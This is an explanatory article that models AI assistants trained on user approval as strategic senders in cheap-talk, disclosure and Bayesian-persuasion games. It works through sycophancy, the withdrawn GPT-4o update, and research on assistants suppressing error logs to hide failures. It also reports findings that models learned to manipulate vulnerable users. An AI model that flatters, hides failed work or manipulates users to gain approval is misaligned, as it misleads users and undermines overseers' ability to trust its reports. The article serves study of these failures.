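# Reward-trained AI assistants as strategic senders: what persuasion games predict when the reward is the user's approval

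## The assistant, the user and the game between them

A sender-receiver game is a model of communication in which one party, the sender, knows something that the other, the receiver, needs to know. The sender chooses what to say, and the receiver reads the message and then makes a decision that matters to both of them. Economists have used such games since the early 1980s to study sellers and buyers, lobbyists and legislators, and prosecutors and judges. The difficulty in each case is that the sender benefits more from some decisions than others, and the receiver knows it.

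AI assistants such as ChatGPT fit this description fairly well. A user asks a question because the assistant has information she lacks, and the company behind it has trained it partly on people's ratings of its answers. The reward therefore depends on how a reader reacts to an answer rather than directly on whether it is true. How much the user can learn from the assistant depends on exactly what the ratings reward, whether the assistant can prove what it says, and whether it has committed itself to a way of answering.

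### Training on ratings

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow a user's questions. They then collect people's judgements of its answers, typically which of two answers to the same question is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they use the reward model to score many of the language model's answers, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt.

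Ratings are only one part of how assistants are trained today. Lambert describes RLHF as one method alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company's reward signals consider whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules of behaviour, and liked by users. In an April 2025 update, the company added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A game in which approval is the sender's whole payoff therefore models only one part of the training. Its predictions should hold best for questions where no other signal catches a wrong answer.

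### The parts of the game

Suppose a user has written a script to tidy up her customer records and asks the assistant whether she should run it. The assistant can tell from the code whether the script will do what she wants or delete half the records, but she can't. Her plan is to run the script, and the plan is sound if the script will do what she wants and unsound if it will delete half the records.

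The *state* is whether the user's plan is sound. Before she reads the answer, she gives the plan some probability p of being sound, her *prior*. The assistant observes the state and sends its answer as a *message*. The user revises her probability to form her *posterior*, then takes an *action*, either going ahead with the plan or dropping it. Each side then collects a *payoff*. In *Lecture 4*, a set of graduate course notes on communication games, Wolitzky (2024) writes both payoffs as functions of the action and the state, so the wording of the message matters only through what it leads the receiver to do. A model of an assistant rewarded for approval needs a slightly wider formulation, since the user's rating may depend on what she believes as well as what she does.

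The user's payoff is 1 if her decision fits the truth (going ahead with a sound plan or dropping an unsound one) and 0 otherwise. If her posterior probability that the plan is sound is 0.6, going ahead gives her a 60% chance of being right and dropping the plan a 40% chance. She therefore goes ahead when her posterior is above 1/2 and, by convention, when it is exactly 1/2.

Bayes' rule fixes how she gets from prior to posterior. For a message m,

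posterior = p × P(m if sound) / [p × P(m if sound) + (1 − p) × P(m if unsound)].

Suppose p = 0.3 and the assistant calls every sound plan "sound", but also calls one in five unsound plans "sound". Among 100 such users, 30 have sound plans, and all 30 hear "sound". Of the 70 with unsound plans, 14 hear "sound" and 56 hear "unsound". In total, 44 users hear "sound" and 30 of them have sound plans, so a user who hears "sound" has a posterior of 30/44, or about 0.68, and goes ahead. A user who hears "unsound" has a posterior of 0 and drops the plan. Altogether, 86 of the 100 users decide correctly.

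A message is weaker evidence the more often the sender would send it even when it is false. If the assistant flatters more and calls half of the unsound plans sound, 65 users hear "sound" but only 30 of them have good plans. The posterior probability that a plan is good after hearing "sound" is then only 0.46, and a user who knows the assistant's habits no longer acts on that word.

In the first case, 44 users hold a posterior of 30/44 and 56 hold a posterior of 0, so the average over all 100 is 0.3, the same as the prior. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) call a distribution of posteriors Bayes-plausible when its average equals the prior. If receivers read the sender's messages correctly, the sender can make some of them more hopeful only by making others less so.

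### Equilibrium, full revelation and babbling

The user's best reading depends on the assistant's policy, and the policy that earns most approval depends on how she reads. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which the two fit together. Wolitzky gives the definition as three conditions. In every state, the sender uses only messages that earn it the most, given how the receiver responds. After every message, the receiver takes the action that is best for her, given her posterior. And her posterior follows from the sender's actual strategy by Bayes' rule, for every message that the sender does send. (For a message that it never sends, Bayes' rule gives no answer, and the theorist has to specify her belief separately.)

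*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, illustrates the definition with a small example. The world is in state A or state B with equal probability, the sender sees which, and both players earn 1 if the receiver's action matches the state and 0 if it doesn't. Without communication, the receiver guesses, and each player earns 0.5 on average. If the sender can use one symbol for A and another for B, and the receiver acts accordingly, both earn 1 and neither could do better by changing strategy. Swapping the two symbols works equally well, as long as the receiver also swaps how she reads them.

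Both of these are cases of *full revelation*, in which the receiver can infer everything the sender knows about the state. Full revelation doesn't require the sender to be literally truthful. If an assistant called every sound plan unsound and every unsound plan sound, a user who knew this could still work out which plans were sound, though a user who took its answers at face value would be wrong about every plan.

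The same game has a third equilibrium, in which the sender picks its symbol without regard to the state and the receiver ignores it. The receiver has no reason to heed a message that carries no information, and the sender gains nothing by becoming informative if the receiver will ignore it anyway. Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*. It exists in every game where the sender can send any message without penalty and nobody can check it, even when, as here, the two sides want exactly the same thing. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a machine learning training run that ends with an unused channel may have converged, but to the wrong equilibrium. Other outcomes fall between babbling and full revelation, such as that of the assistant that flattered one unsound plan in five. That example showed what the user would infer but not whether the assistant would gain by flattering more, so it did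 not establish that the policy is part of an equilibrium.

### Three assumptions about messages

The main models of communication differ in what the sender can do with a message, and they differ widely in how much the receiver learns.

In *cheap talk*, messages have no direct effect on payoffs, nobody can check them, and they bind no one. The assistant may answer "your plan is sound" in either state. It chooses its answer after seeing the state, so a proposed policy is stable only if the assistant could not do better in any state by giving a different answer.

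In *verifiable disclosure*, the sender cannot fake evidence. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguishes this from cheap talk by letting the available messages depend on the state. The game is cheap talk if every message is available in every state, and the sender must tell the truth if each state has only its own message. Disclosure models lie between these two cases. An assistant might point to the line of the script that deletes records, or supply a test that the user can run herself. It can produce such evidence only if it exists, but can always leave it out.

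The third assumption is *commitment*, and the model built on it is *Bayesian persuasion*. Before learning the state, the sender fixes a rule that gives the probability of sending each message in each state, and the receiver knows this rule. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor chooses what investigation to conduct and must by law report the full outcome to the judge. The prosecutor can design a lopsided investigation but cannot distort or hide its findings. Wolitzky notes that commitment widens the range of possible outcomes because a message no longer has to be the sender's best choice in the state where it is sent. The rule only has to benefit the sender on average across states. Whether training an assistant and then freezing it amounts to this kind of commitment is a separate question.

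*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) fits all three models into one framework, designed for laboratory experiments. The sender announces a rule for choosing messages, then learns the state and may privately revise the rule. The message comes from the announced rule with probability ρ and from the revised one with probability 1 − ρ. The framework also varies whether the sender can misreport the state or only withhold it. If ρ = 0, the game is cheap talk when the sender can misreport and verifiable disclosure when it can't. If ρ = 1 and the sender can misreport, the game is Bayesian persuasion.

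Fréchette and colleagues show that stronger commitment should make the sender reveal more when it could otherwise lie, but less when it could otherwise only withhold information. At full commitment, the receiver learns the same amount in both cases. Making an assistant stick to a policy can therefore help or hurt users, depending on which of these it could otherwise do.

### Who the sender is

One candidate for the sender is the trained policy itself, whose payoff is the training reward. A sender's strategy in game theory is a map from states to probabilities over messages, and a language model's policy already has that form. Cheng and You (2025) use this setup in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. They gave a language model the state, the prior and both sides' payoffs in its prompt. A second language model with fixed parameters read the first model's message and chose an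 action, and they trained the first model by reinforcement learning on a reward computed from that action.

The other candidate is the company that decides how to train the assistant. Its payoff may be something other than the user's approval, such as subscriptions or a reputation for accuracy. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026), the company chooses the reporting policy. The user doesn't know how reliable the assistant is, and the company wants it to look as reliable to her as advertised. The model doesn't reward agreement with the user, but the best policy can still lean toward what she already believes. The choice of sender therefore changes both the payoff and who could make a commitment.

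Under neither reading does the assistant have to intend anything. Game theorists write of what a sender "wants", but all the theory needs is behaviour that shifts toward whatever has paid. A very simple learner makes the point. It keeps a table with one number Q for each pair of state and message, its running estimate of what that message earns in that state, and after each round it updates the entry it has just used:

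new Q = old Q + α × (payoff received − old Q).

With α = 0.1, an estimate of 0 becomes 0.1 after a payoff of 1. The learner then favours messages with higher estimates but occasionally tries others. If calling unsound plans sound gets more approval, its entry in the table rises and the learner sends that message more often, even though the table contains nothing about users, their beliefs or deception.

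Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two such learners play a cheap-talk game, one as sender and the other as receiver. The sender's ideal action exceeded the receiver's by a fixed amount, called the bias. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias, and most runs settled on an equilibrium. At the few levels where play did not reach an equilibrium, the players lost very little as a result. The sender's messages became less informative as the bias grew, as theory predicts for rational players.

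That supports using equilibrium to predict how trained systems behave, but only up to a point. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, kept the learning sender but gave it a receiver who always knows its current policy and responds optimally. Their sender also never completely stops experimenting. When the two sides' interests coincided, learning led to informative messages even from an uninformative start, and any stable outcome delivered at least 98% of the possible gain from communication in their baseline case. When interests diverged, no outcome was stable. The sender kept inflating its reports and the receiver kept adjusting, and in simulations this process conveyed more information than the best equilibrium would have. An assistant still in training, with users who adapt quickly, might therefore be more informative than the equilibrium models predict.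 However, a sender that learns with a table of a few states is very different from a language model, as Calvano and colleagues acknowledge.

### Two users and two kinds of approval

The script example becomes a solvable game once we add numbers. Suppose one user is doubtful, with p = 0.3, and another is confident, with p = 0.7. The doubtful user faces the same decision problem as the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow, who starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt, scores 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, and convicts once the posterior reaches 1/2.

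Approval comes in two forms. Under *threshold approval*, the user gives a thumbs-up exactly when her posterior is at least 1/2, the level at which she goes ahead with the plan. The assistant earns 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise, whatever the truth about the plan. Under *graded approval*, her rating rises continuously with her posterior, and in the simplest version it equals the posterior. An answer that moves the doubtful user from 0.3 to 0.4, or the confident user from 0.7 to 0.9, raises a graded rating. It earns nothing extra under threshold approval, because the doubtful user still drops the plan and the confident user still goes ahead. In both forms, the user rates the answer before she finds out how the plan turned out.

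The two benchmarks are no information and full revelation. A user who learns nothing from the assistant acts on her prior, so the doubtful user drops every plan and the confident user goes ahead with every plan. Each is right 70% of the time, because 70% of the doubtful user's plans are unsound and 70% of the confident user's are sound. Under full revelation, both users are always right.

| User | What she learns | What she does | Correct decisions | Thumbs-up under threshold approval |
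|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful (p = 0.3) | Nothing | Drops every plan | 70% | 0% |
| Doubtful (p = 0.3) | Everything | Goes ahead with sound plans only | 100% | 30% |
| Confident (p = 0.7) | Nothing | Goes ahead with every plan | 70% | 100% |
| Confident (p = 0.7) | Everything | Goes ahead with sound plans only | 100% | 70% |

Full information raises the share of correct decisions by 30 percentage points for both users. If the assistant is rewarded for thumbs-up, full information raises its approval rate by 30 points with the doubtful user and lowers it by 30 points with the confident one.

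## What user approval rewards

A user who clicks thumbs-up right after reading an answer doesn't yet know whether her script will delete her records, so her rating can depend on the truth only through what the answer led her to believe. If q is her posterior probability that the plan is sound, the assistant's payoff is a function R(q). For threshold approval, R jumps from 0 to 1 at q = 1/2, and for simple graded approval, R(q) = q.

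R depends on the user's posterior, not on the state. If the word "sound" raises her posterior to 0.68, the assistant earns R(0.68) for using it, whether the script is good or will wipe half her records. The assistant's knowledge affects its answers only if some policy that uses this knowledge earns more approval than one that ignores it.

If the user instead gives the rating after the outcome, the same word can earn a thumbs-up in one state and a thumbs-down in the other. This brings the assistant's payoff much closer to the user's, which is why *RLHS* (2025) and similar proposals have people judge answers with hindsight. The match is still imperfect, because a user who drops a sound plan on bad advice may never find out that the advice was bad.

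### Going ahead, agreement and comfort

A user may approve of an answer because it lets her do what she wanted, agrees with what she already thought, or makes her feel better. Each of these reasons makes her approval diverge from her own payoff in a different way.

She takes whichever action is more likely to be right, so her own expected payoff is the larger of q and 1 − q. It is highest, at 1, when she is certain either way, and lowest when q = 1/2.

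Threshold and graded approval both describe a user who hopes to go ahead. Reliable bad news is as useful to her as reliable good news, because either lets her decide correctly, but only good news earns approval. Threshold approval also reaches its maximum at q = 1/2, where her decision is as likely to be wrong as right.

Agreement depends on what the user believes about the plan, not what she hopes. It can be modelled simply as R(q) = 1 − |q − p|, which is highest when the answer leaves her belief unchanged. With the confident user (p = 0.7), hope and agreement usually favour the same answer. With the doubtful user (p = 0.3) they conflict, because she would like to run the script but already suspects that it is faulty, and an assistant rewarded for agreement would confirm her suspicion. Information in this game has value only if it changes a decision, so the answers that agreement rewards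 most, those that leave her belief unchanged, have no value to her. An assistant that tells either user nothing gets a reward of 1 every time, while one that reveals everything gets 0.58 on average.

Comfort depends on the wording as well as the belief, so the payoff becomes R(q, m), where m is the message. An assistant can tell the user that her script will delete half the records and add that this is an easy mistake to make. If the reassurance earns approval in either state, it does her no harm. The conflict arises when the comforting answer blurs or omits the bad news. Models seem to favour comforting answers more than people do. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 11 models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more often than humans did. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models affirmed whichever side the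 user took.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches an assistant when the rater cannot see everything it did. In their model, the assistant carries out a task in several steps. The full sequence of events s has a return G(s), which is its true value to the rater. She sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and uses it to form a belief B(s | o) about what happened. When she compares two attempts, she is more likely to choose the one with the higher expected return under that belief.

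The training procedure treats her choices as if she had seen everything. With enough comparisons, and if each sequence of events always produces the same observation, it learns not G but

G_obs(s) = the average of G under the belief B, given what the rater sees when s happens.

The true value of a policy π is J(π), its average of G. Training instead maximises J_obs(π), its average of G_obs. In sender-receiver terms, the observation is the message, B is how the receiver interprets it, and G_obs is an approval payoff that depends only on the receiver's posterior. The correspondence is incomplete because Lang and colleagues don't consider an assistant that tells the rater how the task went. In the example below, the assistant can hide a failure but cannot fake a success.

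They then define two errors for each sequence of events:

- Overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)).
- Underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Averaging over everything that a policy might lead to gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). Two kinds of failure follow, each defined relative to a reference policy π_ref:

- *Deceptive inflation*: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The rater overestimates the assistant's work by more, and the policy looks better to her.
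- *Overjustification*: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The rater underestimates the work by less, but the policy is actually worse.

Overjustification counts as a failure even though it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

The paper's main theorem is that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the optimal one. The proof uses the identity J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π), which says that the gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals overestimation minus underestimation. The selected policy looks at least as good as the optimal one but is worse, so its gap must be larger. That requires higher overestimation or lower underestimation.

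In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 to the rater, and a working CUDA installation is worth another 10. A failed attempt lowers the value by 5, or by 6 if the assistant suppressed the error messages. If the log shows that the drivers were installed but nothing about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or tried, failed and hid the failure. The results depend on how likely the CUDA installation is to succeed and how strongly the rater suspects a hidden failure when she sees such a log.

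| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Value to the rater | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When both probabilities are 50%, the best policy is to try with normal logging, but RLHF selects the policy that suppresses errors. A hidden failure has a true return of −5, but the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant just stopped, which would be worth 1, so she values the ambiguous log at −2. This is deceptive inflation, and she overestimates the return by 1.5 on average. The inflation persists until she puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6. In simulations, the trained behaviour switched at exactly the predicted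 threshold.

If the attempt has a 10% chance of success, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But the rater is now so suspicious that she would rate stopping very poorly. RLHF therefore selects the attempt with normal logging, which will probably fail but proves that the assistant is hiding nothing. This behaviour, called overjustification, shows that a more sceptical rater doesn't always get better behaviour.

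One remedy is to supply the training procedure with the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four test cases and recovered the best policy in three. It failed in the 50% case above because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the rater values each outcome separately.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the basic result as a bound. A worse policy can rank highest only if the extra error in its evaluation is at least as large as the loss in true value. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a test in which rewarding a model for correctness rather than approval made its answers more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On a question-answering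 task, evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure.

### What raters prefer

None of this shows that real raters favour agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a preference in data that Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the human rater's choice from these labels.

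Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. The effects were small, with any single feature changing the chance that a rater preferred an answer by at most about 6%. Raters also favored truthful answers. As Sharma and colleagues selected more strongly for answers that scored well under the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

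Agreement isn't always sycophantic, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated sycophantic from appropriate agreement by judging whether each user's claim was valid. People preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (a site where users compare two models' answers) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

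The datasets differed most when users were wrong. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The reward for agreement thus depends heavily on who rates the answers and what they think they are judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a dataset that mostly rewards justified agreement carries some risk, because a model may learn from it that agreement is good in general.

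### How training amplifies a mild preference

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the trained assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard formula for the policy that maximises reward without straying too far from the model's earlier behaviour:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

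where a larger β means stronger optimisation. They prove that training makes agreement with a false belief more common exactly when agreement is positively correlated, among the original model's answers, with the factor e^(β × reward). For small β, this comes down to whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one in 60% of comparisons. Suppose also that the reward depends only on whether the answer agrees or corrects. A reward model fitted in the usual way then scores agreement higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. When β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, which raises its frequency from 20% to 27%. With the same 60 to 40 rater preference, the frequency reaches 66% when β = 5 and 94% when β = 10.

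If raters favoured corrections by the same margin, training would make agreement rarer. If the original model never agreed with false beliefs, training would have no such agreement to amplify. Training may also fail to amplify agreement even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. The reward model is fitted to the strength of preferences as well as their direction, so a few overwhelming wins for corrections can outweigh many narrow wins for agreement.

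Shapira and colleagues measured how often the condition holds, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As the theory predicts, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

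They also propose subtracting just enough reward from agreement with false beliefs to cancel the advantage. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 20%. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect both agreement and falsehood, and on questions where this is possible, the developer could reward correct answers directly.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that ratings are the main source of sycophancy. They tested three small open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These results are compatible with the theory of Shapira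 and colleagues, in which preference training can raise or lower sycophancy. They also mean that an assistant's flattery isn't by itself evidence that it learned to flatter by being rewarded for approval.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed assistant is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. By OpenAI's account, the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's early assessment was that this happened because several changes, including the new signal based on users' clicks, had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first post on the episode, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

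OpenAI's tests before release had not prevented it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because a trial with a small number of users had produced favourable results. That trial relied on thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users approve of flattery when they read it, a test based on their approval will score the flattery as an improvement, just as the reward did.

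The person who clicks to rate an answer also asked the question, so a user with a false belief is judging whether the assistant should have corrected her. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings reward sycophancy more than ratings from independent people do. Chatbot Arena, where users also judge replies to their own questions, shows a large preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle it.

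### A rater who does not adapt

An assistant trained against a fixed reward model learns the best response to the raters whose judgements went into that model. Equilibrium also requires the user to interpret the assistant's messages correctly, given the policy it has learned.

The assistant in the earlier example flatters one unsound plan in five. If its doubtful users know its habits and rate it by threshold approval, they give "sound" a thumbs-up and "unsound" a thumbs-down. A reward model trained on these ratings learns to score "sound" high and "unsound" low. If the developers then freeze this reward model and optimise the assistant against it, the highest-scoring policy is to call every plan sound, for which the reward model predicts 100% approval.

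Users who still read the answers in the old way will go ahead with every plan and be right 30% of the time, compared with 70% if they had no assistant. Once they understand the new policy, "sound" tells them nothing. Their posterior stays at 0.3, they drop their plans, and approval falls to zero. The trained policy was optimal against a reading that its own behaviour had made wrong, so the two were never an equilibrium. (In practice the developer usually limits how far training can move the policy, so the assistant would go only part of the way.)

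The installation example has the same structure. The rater's suspicion is fixed at 50%, whatever the assistant does. If the assistant always suppressed errors, an ambiguous log would always mean a hidden failure, and a rater who knew this would value the policy at its true 3 rather than 4.5. She would then prefer normal logging, at 3.5. Normal logging is part of an equilibrium if she assigns a probability of at least 5/6 to a hidden failure whenever she sees an ambiguous log. An assistant that always logs normally never produces an ambiguous log, so nothing she sees contradicts her suspicion.

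Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the rater knows the policy and the environment and updates by Bayes' rule, then J_obs(π) = J(π), and the incentive to mislead disappears. They call these assumptions unrealistic. The result also requires the rating to equal the rater's expected return. Simple graded approval has a similar effect in the script example. Correct posteriors average out to the prior, so the doubtful user's average rating is 0.3 under every policy, and flattery can raise it only among users who misread the flattery. Under threshold approval, flattery can raise approval even among users who read it correctly. The assistant that flatters one unsound plan in five gets a thumbs-up from 44% of doubtful users who read it correctly, compared with 30% for one that reveals everything.

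Retraining on fresh ratings lets the reward reflect how users have learned to interpret the current policy's messages. In the script example, new ratings from users who had learned that "sound" was meaningless would lower its score, and the next round of training would use that lower score. If repeated rounds settle and users interpret the final policy correctly, the result is an equilibrium. But the rounds may never settle, as happened with the learning sender of Calvano and colleagues when the sender's and receiver's interests diverged.

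Fresh ratings also help only if the raters have found out what the assistant now does, for instance because their plans went wrong. Paid raters who never see outcomes may keep interpreting "sound" as they always did, however often the developer asks them. Users also differ in how much they find out, and an assistant that can tell them apart may treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated user feedback. The models learned to manipulate vulnerable users, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

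## Cheap talk: coarse answers and babbling

If users have learned how the assistant behaves and interpret its answers correctly, but cannot check them, the answers are cheap talk. How much they can convey depends mainly on how far the assistant's reward departs from the user's interests. When the gap is small, the assistant can give informative but vague answers. When the reward depends only on the user's approval, the assistant often cannot tell her anything that would change her decision.

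### A small bias towards good news

A small conflict of interest is easiest to see when the state can take many values. Suppose the user asks what share ω of her customer records the script will tidy correctly, where every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She must choose in advance the share a to leave to the script, and will do the rest by hand. Her loss is (a − ω)², because relying on the script too much leaves errors and relying on it too little wastes her time.

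Suppose the assistant's reward is partly for accuracy and partly for approval, which rises with a because she likes to hear that the script works:

reward = w × a − (a − ω)².

The assistant's reward is highest when a = ω + b, where b = w/2, so the assistant always does best if the user relies on the script b more than she should. Apart from terms that her choice cannot affect, its reward is −(a − ω − b)². This is the sender's payoff in the best-known example of the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which much of the cheap-talk literature builds on.

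Full revelation is impossible here for any positive b. If the user could infer the exact share from each answer, the assistant would do better to send the answer that belongs to a share b higher. Vaguer answers can be stable, however. Suppose one message leads her to choose a₁ and another leads her to choose a higher value, a₂. The assistant sends whichever message brings her closer to ω + b, so it sends the first when ω is low and the second when ω is high. At the boundary t between the two it must be indifferent, which means that its ideal point lies halfway between her two choices:

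t + b = (a₁ + a₂)/2.

A user who knows only that ω lies in some interval chooses the midpoint. With boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1, the condition at each boundary tⱼ becomes

tⱼ + b = (tⱼ₋₁ + 2tⱼ + tⱼ₊₁)/4,

which rearranges to

(tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ) = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. Crawford and Sobel prove that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium in effect reports only which interval contains the state.

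The bias also limits the number of intervals, N. If the shortest has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N(N − 1) must be less than 1/(2b). Two intervals are possible only if b is below 1/4, so only babbling is possible once b reaches 1/4, or equivalently once w reaches 1/2.

When b = 0.12, the maximum is two intervals, because three would require 3 × 2 = 6 to be less than 1/(2b) ≈ 4.17. The first interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the second 0.74. The user chooses 0.13 after the low message and 0.63 after the high one. When ω = 0.26, the assistant's ideal choice is 0.38, halfway between these two, so it is indifferent between the messages. The two messages reduce the user's expected loss by more than half, from 1/12 (about 0.083) if she learns nothing and chooses 0.5, to (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12 (about 0.035).

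In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) calculated the most informative equilibrium at several levels of bias as a benchmark for language models. The models revealed far more than this equilibrium allows.

| Bias b | Weight w on approval | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | User's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
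| 0.04 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 0.16 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 0.50 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

Bad news is more precise than good news. When b = 0.04, the lowest message covers only the worst 1% of cases, while the highest covers the best 49%. The user has little reason to doubt an answer that goes against the assistant's bias, but the assistant would be tempted to send the most favourable answer in many cases.

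The vagueness hurts the assistant too. Its expected loss, measured from its own ideal point, equals the user's plus b². At b = 0.12, this is about 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium, but would be only 0.014 if the assistant revealed everything. The assistant would do better on average with full revelation, but once it knows the state it gains by exaggerating, and the user allows for that.

If the state can take only a few values, even the smallest possible exaggeration may be too large to be worth making. Wolitzky considers a state of 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of b = 3/16, an assistant that sees 0 would rather have the user believe 1/4, which is 1/16 from its ideal of 3/16, so full revelation fails. With a bias of 1/8 or less, exaggerating by one step would put the user's belief at least as far above the assistant's ideal as the truth is below it, so full revelation is an equilibrium.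 A user who asks for one of four grades may therefore learn more than one who asks for a percentage.

### Which equilibrium to expect

There is an equilibrium for every number of intervals up to the maximum, so when b = 0.04 there are four, including babbling. Babbling is hard to rule out, even when interests coincide, because the usual methods for rejecting implausible equilibria depend on how the receiver would interpret an unexpected message. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the sender uses both available words at random, so neither is unexpected.

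Both sides do better on average in the most informative equilibrium, but Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, find this an unconvincing reason to expect it, because the sender already knows the state when it speaks and prefers babbling in some states. For example, with b = 0.12 and ω = 0.38, the assistant's ideal is 0.5. An uninformed user would choose 0.5, while in the two-interval equilibrium the user would choose 0.63.

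Chen and colleagues propose a different test, called "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium passes if the sender, in the lowest possible state, would not want to prove that state to the receiver. Suppose the script will get every record wrong and b = 0.12. Under babbling the user chooses 0.5, far above the assistant's ideal of 0.12, so the assistant would rather she knew the truth and chose 0, and babbling fails. In the two-interval equilibrium she chooses 0.13, which is almost ideal for the assistant, so that equilibrium passes. When b = 0.04, the equilibria with one, two and three intervals fail and only the one with four passes. Chen and colleagues prove that the most informative equilibrium is the only one to pass whenever a regularity condition holds, as it does in this example.

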